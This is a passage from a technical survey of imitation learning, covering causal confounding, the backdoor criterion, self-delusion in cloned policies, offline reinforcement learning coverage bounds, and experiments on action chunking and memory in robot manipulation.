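$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi^\star}\left[\Big(\sum_{h}r_h\Big)\prod_{h}\frac{\pi(a_h\mid x_h)}{P(a_h\mid x_h)}\right].$$

Here r_h is the reward for decision h, and P(a_h | x_h) is how often the recordings show action a_h in state x_h. For a cloned policy every ratio is 1, so the formula gives the expert's return. The ratios are also 1 in the brake-light example, but the formula is wrong there. Reweighting cannot supply a combination that never occurs in the data, such as braking behind a car that isn't braking.

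A hidden variable that affects only the expert's action does not prevent a learner from matching the expert's expected return. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* describes a driver who accelerates in 90 per cent of cases, depending on an unrecorded operating error that affects nothing else. A learner that accelerates at random in 90 per cent of cases has the same expected return as the driver.

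### The backdoor criterion

Cloning can succeed even when the expert uses hidden information. One can find out when by drawing a causal diagram, with an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. A *backdoor path* connects the action to the outcome through an arrow that points into the action, for example action ← brake light → outcome.

For a single decision, Zhang and colleagues prove that the diagram guarantees successful imitation if and only if some set of the learner's inputs blocks every backdoor path. The learner then succeeds by copying the expert's action frequencies given those inputs. If no such set exists, the learner fails in some environment with the same diagram, although the data in a particular case may still contain enough information for imitation to succeed.

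*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) gives the example of a driver who reacts to car horns but is recorded without sound. If the horns depend only on the surrounding cars and the cameras show all of these cars, the learner can match the driver. Without side cameras, there is a case in which the driver always gets a reward of 1 and no learner can average more than 0.5.

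Decisions made in sequence can interact, as in an example by Kumor and colleagues that amounts to a game with two coins. The expert sees the first coin and says whether it is heads or tails. A signal visible to everyone then shows whether the two coins match, and the expert says "same" or "different". The expert earns a point if the two answers together identify the second coin, which they always do. A learner that can't see the first coin has to guess it, so even though it can copy the second answer perfectly, its pair of answers is right only half the time. This problem still satisfies an older criterion for sequences of decisions, because that criterion checks the first answer with the second held fixed.

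The corrected criterion, which *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* calls the *imitation backdoor condition*, checks decisions from last to first, each in a diagram where the learner already makes all later ones. Either the learner's inputs must block every backdoor path from that action to the outcome, or the action must no longer affect the outcome. The second case can arise when a driver picks a lane after hearing an unrecorded traffic report but later picks again based on a visible sign. If only the final lane matters, a wrong first choice by the learner doesn't change the outcome. Kumor and colleagues prove that the criterion is also necessary if the learner may use everything recorded before each decision.

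The examples are deliberately extreme. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* reports simulations of four diagrams, with 10,000 random models each, in which cloning from badly chosen inputs missed the expert's performance by at most 0.27 per cent on average. For the diagram where a perfect match is impossible, the average gap was 0.19 per cent. So the criterion identifies where hidden information can ruin imitation, but is a poor guide to how much it usually reduces performance.

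It also requires a causal diagram, which recordings alone don't generally determine. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) applies the criterion to a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, where it selects position, joint angles and velocities as inputs and excludes a compass reading. Additional inputs can do harm because fixing a variable that two others influence can create a new association between them.

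### Inferring hidden information from history

A learner may be able to infer a hidden variable over time if the variable stays the same for a whole episode. For example, a learner that can't see ice may detect it from how the car responds to the brakes. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, call such problems *asymptotically realizable*, since a learner with a long enough history can act as the expert would. History is much less useful when the hidden variable changes constantly and each value affects what the learner observes only briefly.

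However, the history also contains earlier actions, and these reveal different things when the learner has chosen them. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box, so in the recordings the choice of box reveals the prize's location. A learner that doesn't know the location picks a box at random. If it then applies the pattern from the recordings to its own choice, it becomes certain that the prize is in the box it picked, although the true probability is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a *self-delusion*. To avoid it, the learner must treat its own actions as interventions, which provide evidence only through their effects.

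Swamy and colleagues study a longer version in which the learner repeatedly chooses among several slot machines and receives a noisy signal after each pull. Suppose there are two machines, the expert picks the right one 99 per cent of the time, and the signal is correct 90 per cent of the time. The learner first pulls the wrong machine and receives a negative signal. If it treats the pull as the expert's, the pull multiplies the odds in favour of that machine by 99, and the signal divides them by only 9. The odds are now 11 to 1 in favour of the wrong machine, so the learner usually pulls that machine again, which raises the odds further. A learner that didn't count its own pulls as evidence would correctly put the odds at 9 to 1 against that machine.

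If the signal is correct 99.9 per cent of the time, it divides the odds by 999, and the deluded learner recovers. With two machines, the tipping point comes when the expert and the signal are wrong equally often. A more reliable expert therefore makes the delusion worse, because its choices are stronger evidence. Swamy and colleagues found similarly abrupt transitions in simulations with five machines. In one failing case, the cloned policy did no better than chance after 2,000 pulls. A learner that correctly discounted its own actions matched the expert whenever the signal carried any information.

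Their theorems generalise this contrast. If the learner trains on its own histories, its long-run loss per decision is at most μ times its eventual error, where μ is the recoverability constant. For cloning, the bound contains the sum of all errors since the start of the episode, and in some problems the loss is that large even though the error on the expert's histories tends to zero. DAgger avoids the delusion because the expert labels the learner's own histories. After the learner opens the wrong box, the expert names the other one, and the learner learns that its choices aren't evidence.

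### Copying the previous action

A learner may copy its past actions even when nothing is hidden. Suppose a driver brakes once in every 200 decisions and holds the brake for 20 decisions in a row. The rule "repeat the previous action" agrees with the driver in 198 of every 200 decisions, since it errs only when braking starts and ends. But a car that follows this rule and sets off without braking will never brake. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the *copycat problem*.

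de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a network that sees both the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking. With the dashboard hidden, the same network drives well. They also cite driving results by Wang and colleagues from a video game. A policy that saw the car's past positions predicted the actions in held-out demonstrations better than one that did not, but it had 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4 and covered about half the distance.

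If the pedestrian is visible and the policy class contains the expert, enough demonstrations should eliminate the copying rule, because it fails in every episode in which the driver starts to brake. Experiments by de Haan and colleagues only partly support this. When they added the previous action to the inputs of simulated tasks, cloning sometimes needed many more demonstrations and sometimes failed completely. To fix this, they train a single network on random subsets of the inputs, with the choice of subset as an extra input, then use trial runs or a few queries to the expert to find the right subset. This needs far fewer queries than DAgger. But *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that each form of the problem has so far needed either its own fix or burdensome queries to the expert.

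Some noise is hidden from both the expert and the learner. A brief vibration, for example, might disturb both the measured state and the recorded action, so the two appear related for reasons other than the expert's policy. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, use the earlier trajectory as an *instrument*, a variable that helps predict the current state but is unrelated to the current noise. They prove a bound on the gap between the resulting policy and the expert. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) also distinguishes hidden variables that the expert sees from those the expert does not, and uses history to infer what the expert saw.

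### How well a log covers one policy

Recording the rewards would not solve the brake-light problem. The driver is always right, so every logged reward is 1, whether or not the driver braked. A method that averages these rewards would value both actions at 1, although always braking would earn 0.2 and never braking would earn 0.8. The next theorems therefore assume that nothing important is hidden, but they no longer assume that the learner should match the behaviour policy that produced the data.

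Let d^π(x, a) be the share of decisions in which a comparison policy π is in state x and takes action a, with later decisions discounted. Let d^log(x, a) be the share of the log with that state and action. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, measure coverage by the largest ratio between the two:

$$C_\pi=\max_{x,a}\frac{d^{\pi}(x,a)}{d^{\text{log}}(x,a)} .$$

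If the whole log comes from π, the ratio is 1. If 80 per cent of it comes from π and the rest from a worse policy, the ratio is at most 1.25. If π does something that never appears in the log, the ratio is infinite. Unlike the well-spread condition for continuous states, a finite ratio only requires the log to cover what π does. The comparison policy is usually the best possible policy, and C without a subscript refers to that case.

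### From imitation to offline reinforcement learning

Offline reinforcement learning uses the rewards in the log to look for a good policy. Choosing the action with the highest average reward is risky, because an action tried only once may have earned a high reward by luck. Rashidinejad and colleagues analyse a *pessimistic* learner, which subtracts a penalty from each action's average reward, with smaller penalties for actions that appear more often in the log. If one action averages 0.5 over 990 trials and another earned 1 in its only trial, their formula gives penalties of about 0.06 and 2, so the learner picks the first action.

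For episodes with a single decision and at least two states, they prove that the regret relative to the best policy is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{S\,(C-1)}{N}}+\frac{S}{N},$$

where S is the number of states and N the number of recorded decisions. No method can do better in general, apart from logarithmic factors. With 50 states and 10,000 decisions, and ignoring constants, the bound is 0.005 for C = 1, about 0.027 for C = 1.1 and 0.076 for C = 2. Near C = 1 the fast rate from imitation learning applies, and halving the bound takes twice the data. For larger C it takes almost four times as much.

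The pessimistic learner doesn't need to know C. In states where the log consists mostly of the best action, all other actions have large penalties, so the learner in effect imitates. It has to compare rewards only in states where bad actions are about as common as good ones, and C − 1 limits how often it encounters them.

For longer episodes, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove a rate of 1/N when C is within about 1/N of 1, and 1/√N otherwise. The lower bound suggests a smooth transition between these rates here too, but they only conjecture that their algorithm achieves it. With 50 states and γ = 0.99, both bounds exceed the largest possible return, and so guarantee nothing, until the log contains about 50 million decisions, ignoring constants.

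### What cloning guarantees on such a log

Cloning ignores rewards, so its guarantees are about matching the behaviour policy. If the log mixes data from a careful and a careless driver, as many human datasets do, the cloned policy approaches their mixture because its objective doesn't favour the careful driver.

Choosing the most frequent action in each state doesn't solve this. Suppose a log has 900 decisions at easy junctions, all correct, and 200 at a difficult one, of which 99 are correct and 101 wrong. When the learned policy is used, 10 per cent of its decisions are at the difficult junction. C is only about 1.11, but a learner that follows the majority always chooses wrongly at the difficult junction and loses 10 per cent of the available points. A learner that copies the logged frequencies loses about 5 per cent. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for any C between 1 and 2, there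 are problems where following the majority leaves a regret of at least C − 1 even with unlimited data. A learner that uses the rewards can find the right action from the 99 correct examples.

Another option is to clone only the episodes with the highest returns. This can bring C closer to 1, but it leaves fewer episodes and still requires the rewards.

### Rewards in addition to an expert

Cloning would seem the natural choice when the log comes from an expert. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, examine this for tasks in which an episode's return is at most 1, such as grasping an object or failing to. Up to constants and logarithms, their bounds are

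$$\text{cloning: }\frac{(C-1)H}{2}+\frac{SH}{N},\qquad \text{pessimistic learner: }\sqrt{\frac{C\,SH}{N}}+\frac{C\,SH}{N}.$$

The table evaluates them for S = 50, H = 100 and a million recorded decisions.

| Coverage ratio C | Cloning | Pessimistic learner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.076 |
| 1.001 | 0.055 | 0.076 |
| 1.01 | 0.505 | 0.076 |
| 1.1 | Above 1, so no guarantee | 0.080 |

At C = 1, no method can improve on cloning's rate in the worst case, because the regret comes from states missing from the log, where logged rewards don't help. But C can exceed 1 even with an excellent expert, for example if episodes start from different states in deployment than in the log. The bound for cloning then worsens quickly.

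Kumar and colleagues also prove an advantage for offline reinforcement learning when few states are *critical*. A narrow doorway is critical because it requires a particular action, whereas in a wide corridor almost any direction will do. A learner with rewards can settle for any good action in the corridor, while cloning trains a policy to reproduce the expert's exact choices. However, the proof assumes that the log contains every action in every state several times. A deterministic expert takes only one action in each state, so the result covers only experts who vary their actions.

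A third claim is that noisy data can be better than expert data because they show what happens after mistakes. The theorem supporting this claim is weak. Kumar and colleagues give a regret bound of order √H for noisy data and order H for cloning, but these bounds are uninformative because no episode can lose more than 1. Setting a free parameter in their noisy-data bound differently gives about 0.21 for the numbers in the table, which is informative but still far above the 0.005 for cloning.

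The experiments are more persuasive. In three simulated grasping tasks, cloning a scripted expert succeeded in 14.5 to 33.2 per cent of attempts. On the same data, CQL, a pessimistic algorithm, succeeded in 23.5 to 51.9 per cent after careful tuning, but without tuning it was no better overall than cloning. With an equal amount of data from a noisy version of the script, including failures, CQL succeeded in 85.7 to 92.4 per cent of attempts. On human demonstrations of four tasks for a robotic hand, tuned CQL did better than cloning at hammering (78.1 against 71.0 per cent) and worse at opening a door (79.1 against 86.3 per cent). There was almost no difference on the other two tasks.

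## Controlled experiments that vary the expert, the horizon or the data

In a simulator, an experimenter can vary the episode length, the noise in the data or the expert while keeping everything else fixed. Such experiments can show whether ordinary tasks behave like the worst case and which violated assumption causes poor performance, though they can't confirm a worst-case bound.

### Longer episodes

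Foster and colleagues trained experts by reinforcement learning on two tasks whose length they could choose. In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged body has to walk, and the actions are continuous. BeamRider is an Atari shooting game with a finite set of actions. At each horizon H, they cloned the expert from increasing numbers of recorded episodes, using the logarithmic loss. They rescaled the rewards so that the largest possible return didn't depend on H.

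With this scaling, regret can grow in proportion to the horizon H under the older analysis, while the newer bound for deterministic experts does not depend on H if the same rule is used for every decision. The measured regret was the same at every horizon in Walker2d and fell slightly as episodes got longer in BeamRider. Simpler tests on text generation gave a similar but less clear result.

The BeamRider result fits the theorem for finite action sets. The Walker2d result is more surprising, given the exponential lower bounds for continuous actions, though those bounds concern particular systems whose recordings never contain a displacement in one direction. Walker2d starts each episode from a slightly different posture, and every footfall disturbs the body, so the recordings probably contain many small corrections. A gait also repeats, so a longer episode contains more examples of the same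 few movements.

The experiment doesn't rule out compounding error either. Suppose 5 per cent of the cloned walkers stumble in the first second and the others settle into a steady gait. The learner then loses about 5 per cent of the return at any long horizon, even if tiny errors grew exponentially during that first second. Detecting such growth would require comparing the regret with the on-expert error as well as with the horizon H.

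### A stable system built to be hard

Simchowitz and colleagues tested several learners on their own hard construction. The expert keeps the coordinate x₁ at zero, so the largest absolute value of x₁ reached in a run measures the execution error. One learner was an ordinary network trained to minimise squared error, and another was a *diffusion policy*, a network that turns random noise into an action in several small steps and can represent very complicated action distributions. The ordinary network's error grew considerably over time. The diffusion policy did better, and improved further when it executed chunks of four or eight actions.

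Two baselines that had learned nothing, random actions and no action, did best in the end. Their errors were larger than the learners' at first but stopped accumulating because the system is stable by itself. This matches the proof, in which trying to imitate the expert destabilises the system. The diffusion policy's advantage is harder to interpret. Its randomness can depend on the state, so the bound for simple policies doesn't cover it, but it also differs from the ordinary network in design and training loss.

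Zhang and colleagues isolated the effect of chunking by training networks that differed only in how many actions they output at once, from 1 to 16. For training data, they embedded the drifting system, with μ = 1/8, in six dimensions and recorded 100 expert runs of 64 decisions each. Every network reached a training error of at most one millionth. Errors still grew exponentially with the network that chose one action at a time, and chunking reduced this growth.

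This can happen even after nearly perfect training. Near the origin, a network that responds correctly to x₂ but ignores x₁ multiplies x₁ by 1.125 at every decision, or by almost 1,900 over 64 decisions. The theorem on chunking assumes that the predicted chunks fit some stable model, and nothing in the training enforced this apart from a network design that favours an output of zero at the origin. Networks may therefore often meet the condition without explicit enforcement.

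### Disturbing a simulated runner

In their experiments on noise injection, Zhang and colleagues used pretrained networks as experts for two simulated bodies, the two-legged runner HalfCheetah and the more complex Humanoid. Each episode lasted 300 decisions, and they disturbed the expert with noise in half of the episodes, as in the theorem. They compared noise injection with DAgger and with DART, a related method that shapes the noise to resemble the learner's errors. Noise injection collected all its episodes at once, while DAgger and DART spread the same number over five rounds and retrained the learner after each.

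On HalfCheetah, cloning with strong noise did much better than ordinary cloning and about as well as DAgger and DART. The strongest noise shifted each of the six action components by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. On Humanoid, the two interactive methods sometimes did worse than simple noise. DAgger suffers when early versions of the learner perform poorly and fill the data with irrelevant states. However, the Humanoid expert tolerated less noise, because too much makes the body fall over, which ends the episode.

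These results support the theorem's claims that queries aren't necessary and that the noise can stay large as the learner improves. The share of undisturbed episodes mattered less than one might expect, as long as there were enough disturbed ones. This doesn't contradict the lower bound for purely disturbed data, because that bound is uninformative for a body with six action components.

Chunking performed very badly on HalfCheetah. HalfCheetah has no built-in controller that holds the joints at a target position, so it lacks the open-loop stability that the theorem on chunking requires.

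### Teachers whose mistakes enter the recordings

Zhang and colleagues also trained on HalfCheetah recordings with the disturbed actions instead of the intended ones, and performance collapsed. Sriraman and colleagues study learners that must use such data because the teacher itself makes mistakes.

The first task is to add 31 numbers modulo 7, with a teacher whose actions are corrupted with probability 0 or 0.2. The second is GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, with a language model as the teacher. Here the noise comes from the model's *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly it picks each word. If one word is 10,000 times as likely as another at temperature 1, it is only 10 times as likely at temperature 4.

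The experiments compared cloning with *on-policy distillation*, in which the student writes the solution and is trained on the teacher's probabilities for each word. They also tested a new variant, based on NAIL, in which the student writes as it will when in use. This variant then fits a noisy version of the student to the teacher's answers, so the student doesn't have to reproduce the noise. With little noise, it was about as good as the other methods. With strong noise, it did far better than cloning and standard distillation on both tasks.

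The direction of the results agrees with the theorems. If each of the 31 numbers takes one decision, a teacher with a corruption rate of 0.2 completes the sum without a corrupt action about once in 1,000 attempts, and the bound for cloning requires about 1,600 times as much data as without noise. But each task had only one level of difficulty, so the experiments don't show whether cloning's disadvantage grows exponentially with H. The theorems also assume the same rate of corruption at every decision, whereas the higher temperature in GSM8K disturbs uncertain words more than certain ones.

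### Chunking with an expert that has no memory

Most robot policies now execute chunks of actions, and researchers disagree about why this helps. Zhang and colleagues attribute the benefit to stability. Others point out that human demonstrators aren't Markovian. For example, a person may pause for half a second before closing the gripper. A learner given only the latest image can't determine how long the pause has lasted, but a chunk of actions can contain the entire pause.

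To rule out this second explanation, Zhang and colleagues built an expert without memory. The task was tool-hang, in which a simulated robot arm assembles a small frame and hangs a tool on it. They trained a policy on human demonstrations and switched off its randomness, so that this expert always took the same action in the same state. The learner saw the complete state. They trained networks on 100 of the expert's successful runs to predict between 4 and 32 actions at a time, then varied how many of these the robot executed before observing the state again.

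Executing a few actions at a time instead of one raised the success rate drastically, however many the network had learned to predict. Predicting more actions but executing only the first helped much less. Very long chunks were harmful, as expected when the robot acts for 1.6 seconds without feedback. With 50 recordings, a few more actions per chunk again helped, and so did noise injection. Memory in the expert therefore can't be the only reason for chunking, at least when recordings are scarce.

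### Swapping only the expert

Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, argue that it is nevertheless the main reason. They trained diffusion policies that saw the last two camera frames and always predicted 15 actions. The number the robot executed before looking again, called the *execution horizon*, ranged from 1 to 15. They repeated this with different experts on four simulated tasks:

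- FurnitureSim: pick up a table leg and screw it into the table top.
- Push-T: push a T-shaped block into a target position.
- Gear insertion: place a gear on a shaft so that it meshes with its neighbours.
- Kitchen: complete any four of seven household actions, such as opening the microwave.

With human demonstrations, success rose and then fell as the execution horizon grew. With Markovian experts, the best execution horizon was 1 on every task, and success declined almost steadily at longer horizons. The Markovian experts were programs, except in Push-T, where the expert was a network trained by reinforcement learning.

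Human and programmed experts differ in more than memory, for instance in speed and in the variety of their movements. In the kitchen task, the learners' inputs also differed, because only the learner with the programmed expert received a list of the actions to perform. The cleanest comparison is in FurnitureSim, where Zeng and colleagues modified the program itself. They added hidden plans that shifted its target points, pauses of up to 16 decisions, and up to three repeated attempts at aligning the table leg. With these additions, the best execution horizon was again well above 1.

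A policy that sees only two frames can't represent such an expert, so the theorems' realizability assumption fails. The robot's failures fit this explanation. It hovered over the table leg and repeated its approach without ever grasping, or it switched back and forth between two ways of pushing the block. The expert might have made each movement at that point, but not the whole sequence.

#### How a short pause becomes an endless one

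Suppose an expert always pauses for ten decisions. A learner that sees only the current image can at best move on with a one-in-ten chance at each decision. Its pauses then have the right average length, but about 4 per cent last longer than 30 decisions. In practice, Zeng and colleagues found that a policy that had repeated a movement once was likely to repeat it many times. They attribute this to overfitting, since diffusion policies often don't learn the true action frequencies.

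Longer chunks help in two ways. A policy that replans every ten decisions has only a one in ten chance of replanning at any particular ambiguous moment. And if a loop of movements is shorter than the chunk, the robot is already past the point where it might have restarted the loop when it next replans.

### Testing compounding error on the same task

If chunking mainly prevented compounding error, then reducing that error in other ways should favor short execution horizons. Zeng and colleagues tested this on FurnitureSim, using more data, corrections and noise to reduce the error.

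They first varied the number of demonstrations from 100 to 1,000. With 100 demonstrations from the Markovian program, executing four actions at a time worked best. This advantage disappeared at 200 demonstrations, and adding more had little effect on the best execution horizon. With the non-Markovian program, long execution horizons remained useful even at 1,000 demonstrations.

The next experiment used a form of DAgger in which a person marks the moment when a failing robot first goes wrong and the expert takes over from there. This required marking 1,500 failed episodes by hand. After three rounds of 40 corrections each, the best execution horizon was slightly shorter for the Markovian expert and not noticeably different for the other expert. The corrections fixed missed insertions but not the endless hovering, because they came from the same expert with hidden pauses and so contained the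 same ambiguity.

DAgger's guarantee depends on the error of the best policy in the class, which stays large here because no policy with two frames can follow the expert.

Noise injection raised the success rate at some settings for both single actions and long chunks, and didn't clearly favour either. Zeng and colleagues don't consider this a clean test. Their expert had a memory, unlike the one in the theorem, and a disturbance could leave it in a different stage of its hidden plan. Noise also makes the later actions in a chunk harder to predict, because they respond to disturbances that happen after the prediction.

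Only one task, screwing in a table leg, supports the conclusion that memory matters more than compounding error. Small errors may have worse consequences in other tasks.

### The dispute over tool-hang

Zhang and colleagues found that chunking helps with a deterministic Markovian expert, but Zeng and colleagues found that it hurts. One of the two explanations Zeng and colleagues suggest is that the learners in tool-hang had little data. Their own result with 100 demonstrations supports this, since chunking also worked best for imitating a Markovian expert there. The two groups agree more on this point than their conclusions suggest.

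The other explanation is that the researchers kept only the tool-hang expert's successful runs, which were about 70 per cent of the total. Zeng and colleagues point out that this kind of selection can make an expert's recorded behaviour non-Markovian. For example, an expert might reach a fork, choose a slow or a fast route at random, and succeed if it gets to its goal in time. Among the runs that reach the fork late, only those on the fast route succeed. The choice of route in the kept recordings therefore depends on the time, which the learner can't see.

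However, this mechanism requires an expert that acts at random. A deterministic expert takes the same action every time it visits a given fully visible state, so discarding failures affects only which states appear in the data. It may remove the states that lead to failure, leaving a learner that strays into them with no example to follow. This would increase compounding error but would not create a hidden memory.

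The shortage of data is therefore the more convincing explanation. One could test both explanations by repeating the tool-hang experiment with several hundred runs and with an expert that almost never fails. The Markovian experts of Zeng and colleagues succeeded in more than 90 per cent of runs, so selection can't have affected their data much.

### Giving the learner a longer memory

If the problem is that the learner can't see what the expert remembers, giving the learner more past frames should help. Zeng and colleagues increased the number of frames from 2 to as many as 20. With 200 human demonstrations of the FurnitureSim task, the best execution horizon fell from 6 at 2 frames to 1 or 2 at 16 and 20 frames. The other simulated tasks showed the same trend.

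Policies with longer memory need more data. With 200 demonstrations from the non-Markovian program, policies with many frames still did poorly when they executed fewer than four actions at a time. With 1,000 demonstrations, they became the best policies overall, succeeding in 93.2 per cent of test episodes, against 90.6 per cent for the best policy with two frames. Each figure comes from 500 episodes, so the difference is only about one and a half standard errors. The result is stronger evidence that open-loop execution is unnecessary with 1,000 demonstrations than that longer memory is better.

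They also tested two tasks on real two-armed robots. In one, the robot had to shake exactly one pill out of a bottle, and in the other it had to slide a slip of paper into a bag hardly wider than the slip. The table shows the success rate over 20 attempts.

| Task | Frames seen | 2 actions executed | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pill | 2 | 50 | 60 | 75 |
| Pill | 8 | 90 | 80 | 60 |
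| Pill | 12 | 75 | 70 | 60 |
| Paper slip | 2 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| Paper slip | 8 | 85 | 70 | 55 |
| Paper slip | 12 | 75 | 65 | 65 |

With 20 attempts, no single comparison is strong evidence. In the paper task, the best policies with two and eight frames differ by one success. But in both tasks, going from two to eight executed actions improves success by 20 to 25 points with two frames and reduces it by 30 points with eight frames. A robot that executes fewer actions before looking again can stop tilting the bottle as soon as the first pill falls.

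A memory of twelve frames did worse than one of eight, and in one version of Push-T longer memory lowered the success rate considerably. Zeng and colleagues suspect causal confusion, the tendency to rely on misleading cues in the history, which the simulator's sparse images may have made worse. Policies that observe often usually worked best at earlier training checkpoints, so the common practice of training far beyond the lowest validation loss may have made them seem worse than they are.

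### Delayed observations instead of chunks

Lazzati and colleagues vary the learner's policy, comparing chunking with the *delayed* policies from their theorem, which act on an older observation but never commit to a sequence of actions.

The first experiment tested which observation best predicts a human's action. In Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, the best predictor was the observation from ten decisions, or half a second, earlier. If the demonstrators were Markovian and the cameras showed everything relevant, the current observation should be at least as informative. In a task where the robot opens a drawer, predictions from the current and older observations differed mainly when the person paused to secure the handle. A policy that uses the older observation can time such a pause, because that observation still shows the arm on its way to the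 handle.

The next table gives success rates in per cent. The last four rows are tasks, each with 200 human demonstrations, from the Robomimic benchmark, which includes tool-hang. Figures for chunks and fixed delays are for the best length.

| Task | Single actions | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Can | 83.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 96.7 |
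| Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 |
| Tool-hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

On Libero-90, a fixed delay did better than chunking, so committing to a sequence isn't essential there, which agrees with the theorem. On Robomimic, a fixed delay gave only part of the improvement, but choosing the delay at random for every action brought the success rate close to that of chunking. Results were similar on a real robot arm with three simple tasks.

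Lazzati and colleagues explain the remaining gap by *implicit ensembling*. A network that predicts chunks learns to predict each action from many different past observations, much like a group of separate predictors whose mistakes offset one another. Training several networks and combining them raised success on the transport task further, from 12.6 to 41.5 per cent. But averaging one network's predictions for the same action from different past observations gave only 42.2 per cent success on tool-hang, although these averages predicted held-out human actions more accurately than chunks did. The benefit of random delays therefore can't come from better prediction alone, and on-expert error is again a poor guide to execution error.

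#### How much the expert's memory explains

Across the 90 Libero tasks, Lazzati and colleagues found little relation between how much a delay improved prediction of the demonstrator's actions and how much chunking improved success. In several tasks the delay hardly improved prediction, yet chunking raised the success rate considerably. They conclude that non-Markovian behaviour only partly explains why chunking helps, and that compounding error matters too.

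This seems to conflict with the results of Zeng and colleagues, but the measure averages prediction error over the whole demonstration, so it may miss brief stretches where errors make the robot fail. A pause of ten decisions makes up less than 7 per cent of a demonstration with 150 decisions, so it changes the average little, even if the robot gets stuck there every time. The amount of data also differs. Libero has 50 demonstrations per task, although one network learns all 90 tasks together. In FurnitureSim, compounding error was most visible when demonstrations were scarce.

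The two groups also disagree about memory. Lazzati and colleagues report that policies that take a long history as input usually perform very poorly, which they attribute to the amount of data these policies need. Zeng and colleagues obtained good results using network designs suited to long histories and 160 to 581 human demonstrations per simulated task. Even without a history, adding the time as an input could improve a policy. If the environment is Markovian and fully observable, a policy that takes only the current state and the time as input can match how often a non-Markovian expert visits each state at each time step.

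Delayed policies matched chunked policies when the robot chose 15 to 20 actions per second, but not when it chose 50 to 60. Lazzati and colleagues closed much of the gap by treating each group of five actions as one. They suggest that people correct their movements by sight only about 2 to 10 times per second. If someone makes five corrections per second and is recorded at 50 actions per second, only one action in ten reflects a new decision, and the rest continue an earlier one. The same person's behavior is then further from Markovian when recorded at a higher rate.

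## Measurements on human demonstrations: how far people meet the assumptions

The theorems make assumptions about what an expert would do in any state, but a recording shows only what a person did in the states that came up. When positions are continuous, hardly any state comes up twice, so researchers can't directly check whether the person acts the same way each time. They rely mostly on indirect evidence, such as the success of policies trained on different people's recordings. Most of this evidence comes from *teleoperation*, in which a person controls a robot arm remotely.

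### Operators of different skill

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues introduced the Robomimic datasets in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021). For each task, one experienced operator recorded 200 demonstrations, and six operators of varying skill recorded 50 each. The researchers divided the six into three pairs, rated better, okay and worse. All these demonstrations succeed, so the groups differ only in how they performed the task.

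The table gives success rates in per cent for two simulated tasks, moving a can into a bin (Can) and fitting a square nut over a rod (Square). Plain cloning uses only the current observation, while the version with memory also processes earlier ones with a recurrent network.

| Demonstrations | Can, plain | Can, memory | Square, plain | Square, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse pair (100) | 56.7 | 92.0 | 22.0 | 39.3 |
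| Okay pair (100) | 72.0 | 95.3 | 27.3 | 45.3 |
| Better pair (100) | 83.3 | 99.3 | 58.7 | 66.0 |
| All six operators (300) | 86.0 | 100.0 | 52.7 | 78.0 |
| One proficient operator (200) | 95.3 | 100.0 | 78.7 | 84.0 |

Two hundred demonstrations from one skilled person were at least as useful as 300 from six people. But demonstrations from less skilled operators could still help. When Mandlekar and colleagues added the worse pair of operators' demonstrations of the Square task to the better pair's, the success rate of plain cloning fell from 58.7 to 46.7 per cent, while that of cloning with memory rose from 66.0 to 73.3 per cent. The value of a demonstration therefore depends on what the learner can represent.

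Mandlekar and colleagues also made the network with memory predict a single action instead of a distribution with several peaks. A single action would be enough if the expert were deterministic and the learner could see the information the expert acted on. But success rates fell considerably on the mixed operators' data, including a relative drop of 58 per cent on a task where two arms pass a hammer between them. These operators probably did not act deterministically given the learner's inputs, although predicting a distribution can also make training easier for other reasons.

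All these figures are for the best version of the policy from training, which the researchers found by testing many versions in the simulator. Success was 10 to 100 per cent lower when they instead picked the last version or the one with the lowest error on held-out demonstrations. So on human data, too, a small error on the expert's states doesn't ensure that the policy performs well.

### Consistent actions and varied states

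*Data Quality in Imitation Learning* (Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh, 2023) distinguishes two qualities that people often combine when they call data good. Actions are *consistent* if the expert acts similarly in similar states. States are *diverse* if the recordings cover many situations. Diverse states help the learner recover from its mistakes, but a demonstrator who creates diversity by acting erratically also makes the right action harder to learn.

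An experiment on Square tested this with a scripted expert and two kinds of noise. Noise in the arm's movement leaves the recorded actions clean, whereas noise in the expert's choices is recorded. The amounts were matched so that both kinds spread the states equally. With 200 episodes, the learner did only moderately worse with noisy choices than with noisy movement, because random errors average out. With 50 episodes, it did much worse.

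Belkhale and colleagues then measured consistency in the Robomimic data by grouping nearby states and computing how much the actions varied within each group. The next table shows the results for Square, including the success rates of their own cloned policies.

| Operators | Action variance | Decisions per demonstration | Success of cloned policy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One proficient | 0.073 | 150 | 58 |
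| Better pair | 0.062 | 190 | 36 |
| Okay pair | 0.099 | 250 | 12 |
| Worse pair | 0.061 | 350 | 2 |

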